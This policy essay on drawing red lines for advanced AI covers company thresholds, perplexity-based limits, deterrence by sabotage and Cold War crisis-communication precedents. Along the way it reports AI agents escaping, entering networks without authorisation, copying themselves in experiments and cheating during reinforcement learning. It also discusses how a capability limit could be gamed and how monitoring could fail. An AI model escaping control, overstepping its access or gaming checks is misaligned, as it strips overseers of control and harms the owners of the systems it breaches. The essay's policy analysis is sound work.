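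In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Beijing and listed AI systems copying themselves without human approval among their red lines. This shows some agreement between China and the United States, whose rivalry matters most, although the scientists could not commit their governments. That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers gave the models the goal and the tools, so the experiment showed that the models could copy themselves, not that they were inclined to. Violations are also hard to recognize when anyone may download a model, because a copy made by an agent looks like any other. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its incidents.

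An attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a hospital network, is easier to see. Victims of a blackout notice it at once, though they may not know for weeks whether software caused it or who ran that software. What counts as critical infrastructure is less clear. The American government's list has sixteen sectors, including food, commercial buildings and information technology, so on a broad reading the break-in at Hugging Face was already such an attack. A list covering only systems whose failure would quickly kill people would draw a clearer line. Governments have also endorsed a peacetime norm against damaging one another's infrastructure, although cyber attacks between states have tested it.

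The limit on helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties has the strongest support. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, and no AI company defends giving such help. But "substantial help" is a matter of degree. A model may explain something that is also in a textbook, save an expert a week, or guide a beginner past a problem he couldn't have solved alone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out. Outsiders would rarely see a model cross the limit, since it could give the help in a private conversation, and the first visible sign might be an attack.

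### Lines drawn by companies and by law

Companies usually base their thresholds on what a model can do, whether or not it has done it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for a model that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Such a model would need safeguards even during development.

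In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". It therefore required software to monitor the models' reasoning whenever they use tools, not only during training and tests. The model behind the July incident was comparable in scale to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a similar failure with an Astra model could be considerably worse.

A threshold of this kind works as a gate that a company may pass once it has shown that it has taken certain precautions. Gates can greatly reduce risk, but a rival who sees a company pass through one learns that the company is continuing, whereas a firebreak would have led the rival to expect it to stop.

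A company also judges for itself whether it has reached its own threshold. The evaluation group METR got unusually good access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based mainly on what it expected from future models. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access and for announcing that it had met the threshold. But its competitors have to take much of this on trust, because the secrecy Anthropic considers necessary makes the threshold hard for them to check.

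EU law defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify under these headings, but a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed also makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable. The category is useful for collecting reports, but it does not separate limited incidents from catastrophic ones, because it covers any number of deaths from one to millions.

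Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales. If a company thought it had a one-in-three chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be 1% of its yearly sales. The company might think a few weeks' lead over a competitor is worth more than that.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. The organisers gave examples of possible limits, from keeping AI out of nuclear command to banning AI that copies itself and AI that people can't shut down, but didn't insist on a particular set. This breadth probably helped to attract signatures, but governments still have to choose the limits, which is the hardest part. The deadline is now less than four weeks away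 and will very probably pass without an agreement.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

Developers could agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they know how to control them, rather than wait for an agent to do harm. Of the candidates, this most resembles a firebreak, because it has real opponents on both sides. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's summary, their statement said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

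Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs' choice between holding back and racing to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose each of two companies values a year at 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both prefer holding back together to racing together.

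If the choice repeats, an agreement can hold if each company can see what the other does. Over five years, each company gets 15 if both hold back. A company that cheats gets 4 in the first year. If its rival notices and races from then on, the cheater gets 1 in each of the other four years, for a total of 8. With these numbers, a company gains by cheating only if its rival fails to notice for at least four of the five years.

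On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed such an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The agreement would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

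OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that actually comes next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so it falls as the predictions improve. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of equally likely choices. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight words.

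This number is attractive partly because developers calculate it anyway and it requires no judgement about which abilities are dangerous. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman also argues that the measure would help companies keep their promise under a White House accord to set safety standards.

#### Kaplan's objections

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

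His first objection is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

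| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

The measure is also easy to game. A developer could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z, though it would then predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared. If one item in a thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each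 of them a probability of about one in ten trillion, the average loss would rise by about 0.03, because the natural logarithm of ten trillion is about 30. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, if OpenAI's figures are in the same units.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. If it restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in unintended ways. Anthropic says there is evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In its account of July, OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a reinforcement learning run that helped produce the model responsible, which supports Kaplan's concern.

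Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who first proposed the measure, had already acknowledged that it ignores progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. He suggested combining it with other measurements, so Kaplan's examples are a stronger objection to a limit based on loss alone than to Pachocki's full proposal. Kaplan wants to add a test of the finished model's abilities, a test of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing down.

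More measurements would give a better picture of the danger, but they would also make the line harder to recognise. Even a single number raises Schelling's question about small nuclear weapons, since 0.89 is no more natural a place to stop than 0.88. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The rule that people must be able to monitor a model has a clearer meaning, though monitoring can also get worse gradually.

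Outsiders would find it hard to see a breach. Anthropic also disclosed, Faisal reports, that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold above which California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models applies. Outside analysts had assumed far larger training runs, even though the size of a run ought to be easier to estimate than a model's loss. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside AI companies.

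Both companies have paused or delayed work on their models, which is better evidence of what they believe than an essay. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run after the July incident. In September, after another agent escaped, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. But each company chose its own pause and could end it at any time, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did.

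| Proposed line | Discrete? | Can others see a crossing? | Do developers and governments believe in it? | Is it costly to cross? | Who guards it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entry | Mostly | Often late | Yes, but agents have crossed it | Pauses and possible fines | Developers' monitors, when they are running |
| Self-copying | Mostly, except for downloadable models | With difficulty | Many scientists do | Unknown | The developer |
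| Attack on critical infrastructure | Only with a short list | They see the damage but not the cause | Governments say so | Probably | Operators and developers |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | No, because help varies by degree | Rarely before an attack | Strongly | Probably | The developer's safeguards |
| Company thresholds | Partly | Only what the company discloses | Each company has its own | Extra safeguards | The company itself |
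| EU serious incident | Partly | Once someone reports it | It is EU law | Fines | The AI Office, afterwards |
| Limit on capability | No | Not without auditors | OpenAI and Anthropic favour some kind of limit | No penalty proposed | Nobody yet |

Self-copying best marks the point at which people might lose control, while the ban on helping with weapons has the most support. However, it would be hard to see when either line had been crossed. A government would probably gain more from making one of these lines easier to monitor than from adding another.

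### When states respond to one another's AI

Unlike a malfunctioning agent, rival governments can bargain, and an incident could involve them by mistake. According to CircleID, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, in a campaign it linked to China, had used its Claude Code agent to spy on about 30 organisations, with 80% to 90% of the work done without direct human control. To the victims, the campaign might have looked much like the break-ins of 2026, which no government had ordered. If an escaped American agent entered a Chinese defence company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

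Governments might also attack AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers are already in a situation they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

The argument begins with a state that is close to building superintelligence. If it succeeds, it might dominate its rivals, and if it loses control of the system, both it and they might suffer. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its computers or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because each state expects this, it should hold back from a race for dominance.

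MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Under MAIM, a state would instead have to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded, so waiting could mean missing its chance. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is arguably a closer precedent. Iraq did not retaliate directly, but it expanded its weapons programme and hid it better.

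Other critics question whether the threat would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly or sabotage it reliably. A developer could keep copies of its model in several places and resume training after an attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that observation is the main problem. The surprise over how little computing Anthropic had used supports Arnold's argument, since a foreign intelligence service that counted chips might have made the same mistake as the outside analysts.

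Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is dangerous enough to justify sabotage, and a rival's spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 projects, they would identify 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. If the rival attacked every project its spies flagged, about two-thirds of its targets would not have been dangerous enough to justify sabotage.

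Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have a point when they reply to the critics, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Nuclear powers have deterred each other for decades while guessing at each other's thresholds. Leaders worried about an AI project would also usually have weeks or months to decide, rather than the few minutes a missile warning allows. But the extra time helps only if they can use it to find out what the project is doing.

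MAIM would need two lines, the first of which would separate ordinary AI development from a project that rivals would attack. At present nobody can say where that line lies. *Superintelligence Strategy* pays particular attention to AI that carries out AI research without people, because progress could then become very fast. But companies are handing over this work gradually, so a rival would struggle to tell when the research no longer needed people.

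The second line would limit the attack itself, and here the nuclear record is more helpful. A ban on physical attacks would let states attack a project with software but not with missiles, a distinction governments have mostly observed in cyber conflicts so far. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be a conventional strike on the homeland of a nuclear power. The next obvious place to stop would then be the firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres away from cities, which would make such a strike less deadly and perhaps easier to answer with restraint.

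Covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for a malfunction. Once governments know that rivals may be sabotaging them, they have reason to suspect it whenever a large training run fails or an agent attacks its own developer's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A real malfunction could then lead to retaliation against a country that had nothing to do with it.

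## How to set up a limit and repair it after a breach

A government is less likely to mistake a rival's malfunction for sabotage if the two have already agreed on what counts as an attack and how they would explain an accident. They have to do most of this work in peacetime, and much of it is clerical, such as drafting definitions and keeping someone on duty to answer the phone. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear weapons and warships, and their experience suggests which parts are worth copying.

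### Choosing the line and wording it

Nobody will agree to a limit that covers too much. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, called a blanket ban on AI technologies "both unfeasible and unrealistic". A narrower limit is easier to accept but always leaves something out.

India and Pakistan chose a narrow limit in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites, so there is little room to argue about which are protected. But the agreement applies to reactors and plants that handle nuclear material. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during the fighting in 2025. If so, it struck something the agreement never clearly covered.

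Wording can also cause trouble when both sides want a limit. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks. China's foreign ministry calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, China could treat a fault in an ordinary drone's targeting software as a reportable incident while the United States did not.

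Deciding when to set a limit is harder. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an argument for acting now, while military AI is mature enough to use but could still develop in different ways. Armed forces give up less if they accept limits on a technology before building their plans around it. But rules drafted early rely on guesses about how the technology will develop, and those guesses may be wrong.

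### Declaring it

A government can declare a limit on its own, through a joint statement, or in a treaty. Acting alone is quickest but doesn't show that anyone else accepts the limit. Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, but Russia and China are not among them, so it does not create a firebreak between the most likely opponents. A treaty would be stronger evidence of acceptance, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow negotiating one can be.

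When a government declares a line, opponents also learn what lies outside it. In January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered. Still, a government that says "no autonomous weapons near nuclear forces" should expect rivals to conclude that autonomous weapons are acceptable everywhere else.

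A declaration is also only a first step. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that states can't create norms by decree, because norms grow out of how armed forces behave towards each other.

### Making crossings visible

An armed force has to give up some secrecy to show that it is respecting a limit. It can announce deployments in advance, admit observers, or keep records it is willing to hand over later. Compliance is hard to show with AI because, as Horowitz notes, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. He also warns that disclosure could help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective in war.

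Horowitz would start with measures that improve safety without improving capability. His example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The Kennedy administration described these locks in public, hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them. Horowitz concedes that the technical equivalent for AI is unclear.

Norway had told Russia weeks ahead about the research rocket that caused the alarm of January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar operators. A notice about an autonomous weapon would have to reach the people, and perhaps the software, that would otherwise react to it.

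### Arranging what happens after an accident

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Two days later he announced the withdrawal of his missiles over Moscow radio, partly because radio was faster. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think.

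The hotline's value became clear on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Israel said the attack was a mistake. An American carrier launched aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could easily have thought that the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could watch where the aircraft went, which made the message easier to believe. In the Proud Prophet war game, where each side had already fired nuclear weapons at the other, explanations over a hotline convinced nobody.

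The hotline let leaders explain themselves, and an agreement of 30 September 1971 required them to in certain cases. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to do all it could to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other.

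A less obvious clause dealt with false alarms. Each side had to notify the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with the system, and this could create a risk of war. The clause gave a frightened government a respectable reason to ask questions before reacting. It didn't always reassure people, though. After the American false alarm of November 1979, Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger.

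#### Rules for ships

The most useful precedent for autonomous weapons is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier.

The agreement is essentially a set of traffic rules. Crews must use standard signals when they manoeuvre close to each other. They must not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge or simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to judge what distance was safe.

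By Schelling's reasoning, a rule that vague should have worked badly. The two navies' annual meetings probably helped, because they gave the rule a more definite meaning, case by case. The navies went through the past year's incidents, often with photographs. They met quietly and as fellow sailors, so an officer could admit a mistake without embarrassing his government in public.

In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Horowitz writes that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Relations between the superpowers were improving when they signed it, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The agreement also couldn't prevent a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that had sailed into waters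 that the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks, this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. The agreement had been in place for half a century, but it did not clearly cover uncrewed aircraft, which had become common since it was signed.

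Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" to fill this kind of gap. Governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those deployed in the field, and have a forum for discussing accidents. For example, a navy sending ten self-steering patrol boats into a disputed strait might announce the area and dates, and give a radio frequency that a responsible officer would always answer. If one of the boats rammed a fishing vessel, that officer could explain the collision within minutes, and both navies could examine the case at their next meeting.

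Horowitz is cautious about how much this would achieve, because it is hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises also suggest such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. An agreement could therefore make crises less frequent but do little to end one that has already started.

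An agreement to report accidents would require very little. No army would have to give up a weapon, and no one would have to define autonomy precisely, because a government could report an accident without settling whether the machine or its operator was to blame. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that even adversaries agreed on rules for managing encounters in earlier periods of military innovation.

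### The United States and China in 2026

In May, before Trump travelled to China, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) urged him to seek measures that would guard against accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military innovation. The United States and China have since acted on some of what Horowitz recommends. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed on the AI incident channel and promised to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News.

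American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to communicate quickly, as Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports. Later that month, in Shanghai, the two militaries reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They hold this review every year, much as the American and Soviet navies did. Horowitz suggests using it as the basis for an autonomous incidents agreement.

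The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the promise that Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone strike, while the second might cover only the start of a war.

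The incident channel is similarly vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. OpenAI says one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June during a training and testing exercise. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to use the channel if the service had been Chinese.

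Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangements cannot be enforced or verified, and judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. By that modest standard they are progress, but only if governments use them. In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments that cut off communication to show anger lose it when they are most likely to misunderstand each other.

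### When to believe "it was an accident"

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu. It killed nobody, but Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, recall fears that Pakistan might respond in kind. For two days, Pakistan had to judge what the missile meant without a public explanation from India. Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March, and India publicly admitted it only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction. India later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

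An earlier message would have helped, but a government that attacked on purpose might send the same one. Suppose that 100 incidents look like attacks, of which 20 are deliberate and 80 are accidents. If the government responsible says "it was an accident" after 90% of the accidents and 50% of the deliberate attacks, the victims receive 72 true messages and 10 false ones. A message therefore lowers the chance that an incident was deliberate from 20% to 12% (10 in 82).

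If the two sides had agreed to share the weapon's logs, lying would be harder. Suppose false messages then followed only 5% of deliberate attacks. Only one message in 73 would be false, so the chance that an incident followed by a message was deliberate would fall to 1.4%. The table also covers a crisis, when the victim might reasonably think that 60% of such incidents are deliberate.

| Incidents that are deliberate | Deliberate attacks followed by a false message | Chance of intent after a message | Chance of intent after silence |
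|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% | 45% | 88% |
| 60% | 5% | 7.7% | 93% |

In a crisis, a victim that receives a message without logs would still see a 45% chance that the attack was deliberate, which helps explain why such notices can fail when governments need them most. Logs make a large difference in both situations, but they also make silence more damaging. Once honest governments can easily prove an accident, a government that says nothing looks guilty. A country that signs such an agreement and then takes two days to work out what happened could be worse off than if it had never signed.

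The 5% figure is only as reliable as the logs. Every night, a military could give its rival a short mathematical fingerprint of that day's log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but after an accident the rival could use it to check that nobody had altered the log after the fingerprint was made. The rival couldn't tell whether someone had falsified the log as it was written, so a government that planned an attack far enough ahead might still get away with a lie.

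### Stops for events too fast for people

None of this helps if two automated systems fight each other for a minute before anybody can reach a telephone. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association want binding rules requiring any autonomous weapon to switch itself off when it loses radio contact with its human controllers. Kimball calls for technical talks on building automated "firebreaks", which would really be circuit breakers, into command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

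The best example of a successful machine stop is the five-second pause in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which American regulators later reconstructed second by second. At 2:32 p.m., one company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

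At 2:45 and 28 seconds, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange calculated that the next trades could push the price outside a preset range, and it stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price steadied and then rose. The pause interrupted a loop in which the traders' programs were reacting to one another, without giving them any new facts about the economy.

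Many individual shares traded elsewhere, without such a stop, and kept falling for several minutes. Some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the plunge.

The five-second pause worked because every order for that contract passed through one exchange. It could stop buyers and sellers at the same instant, so nobody gained by continuing. Two armies have no shared system that can stop them both. Each can stop only its own weapons, and the first to do so risks being hit while it waits. Missiles already in the air will keep going, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship the way the exchanges cancelled bad trades the next morning.

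A one-sided stop could still help. In the earlier example, two automated systems each answered an attack with one 20% stronger, and the attacks grew about 38-fold in ten rounds. If one army allowed its system only two automatic replies before requiring a human decision, the other side's next attack would be about twice as strong as the first. If the human then chose not to reply, the exchange would end, because the other system would have no new attack to answer. The army that stopped would have to absorb that last attack, and an enemy who knew the limit could exploit it by continuing to attack.

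Automatic stops can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that suspended share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. On the rule's fourth day the market shut within half an hour of opening, and regulators scrapped the rule that evening. A commander who expected his weapons to lock might likewise fire them early.

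Armies that use lock-on to get around jamming are unlikely to accept Klare and Liang's proposal, because it would let an enemy disable their weapons with a jammer. They might accept it for weapons near nuclear forces, where a mistaken strike could do far more harm than a failed mission.

### Signs that a line is failing

A limit can weaken for years before anyone openly abandons it. Changes in how governments talk about breaches are a useful early sign. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the World Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. Syria's denials that it used gas had a similar effect. It would have been a worse sign if Syria had openly claimed that gas was a weapon like any other.

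Preparations are harder to fake than statements. Even if an army's official policy hasn't changed, it is turning the human decision into a formality when it trains operators to approve targets faster than they can examine them, or buys systems that work only without human approval.

The procedures that support a limit can also decay. Notices start to arrive late, or annual meetings get cancelled over unrelated disputes. A fall in reported accidents could mean either that fewer are happening or that people have stopped reporting them. Reports of minor incidents are reassuring because they show that officers still take the rule seriously enough to file them.

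### After a first breach

A limit can survive a first breach, as the ban on poison gas did after Iraq's attacks in the 1980s. Other governments' response seems to matter. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations declared the annexation void and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. Most governments also refused to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but they imposed fairly mild penalties, and in 2022 Russia claimed four more Ukrainian regions. Russia was far more dangerous to confront than Iraq, so the comparison can't prove that a firmer response would have worked.

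A breach can lead to a clearer rule. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials first denied knowing what had happened, then claimed the aircraft was spying. In May 1984, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, including the Soviet Union, adopted an amendment stating explicitly that countries must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

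This is probably the closest precedent for a first deadly mistake by an autonomous weapon, because the likely cause would also be a misidentified target. The government responsible could ground the system, hand over the logs and compensate the families. The United States eventually paid $61.8 million to relatives of the people killed when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, without accepting legal liability. The government that was attacked could demand all this without concluding that the limit no longer applies, and could keep its own reply within it.

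The 1984 amendment did not end such disasters. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, then admitted that its forces had mistaken the aircraft for a hostile target, but it did not claim a right to shoot down airliners.
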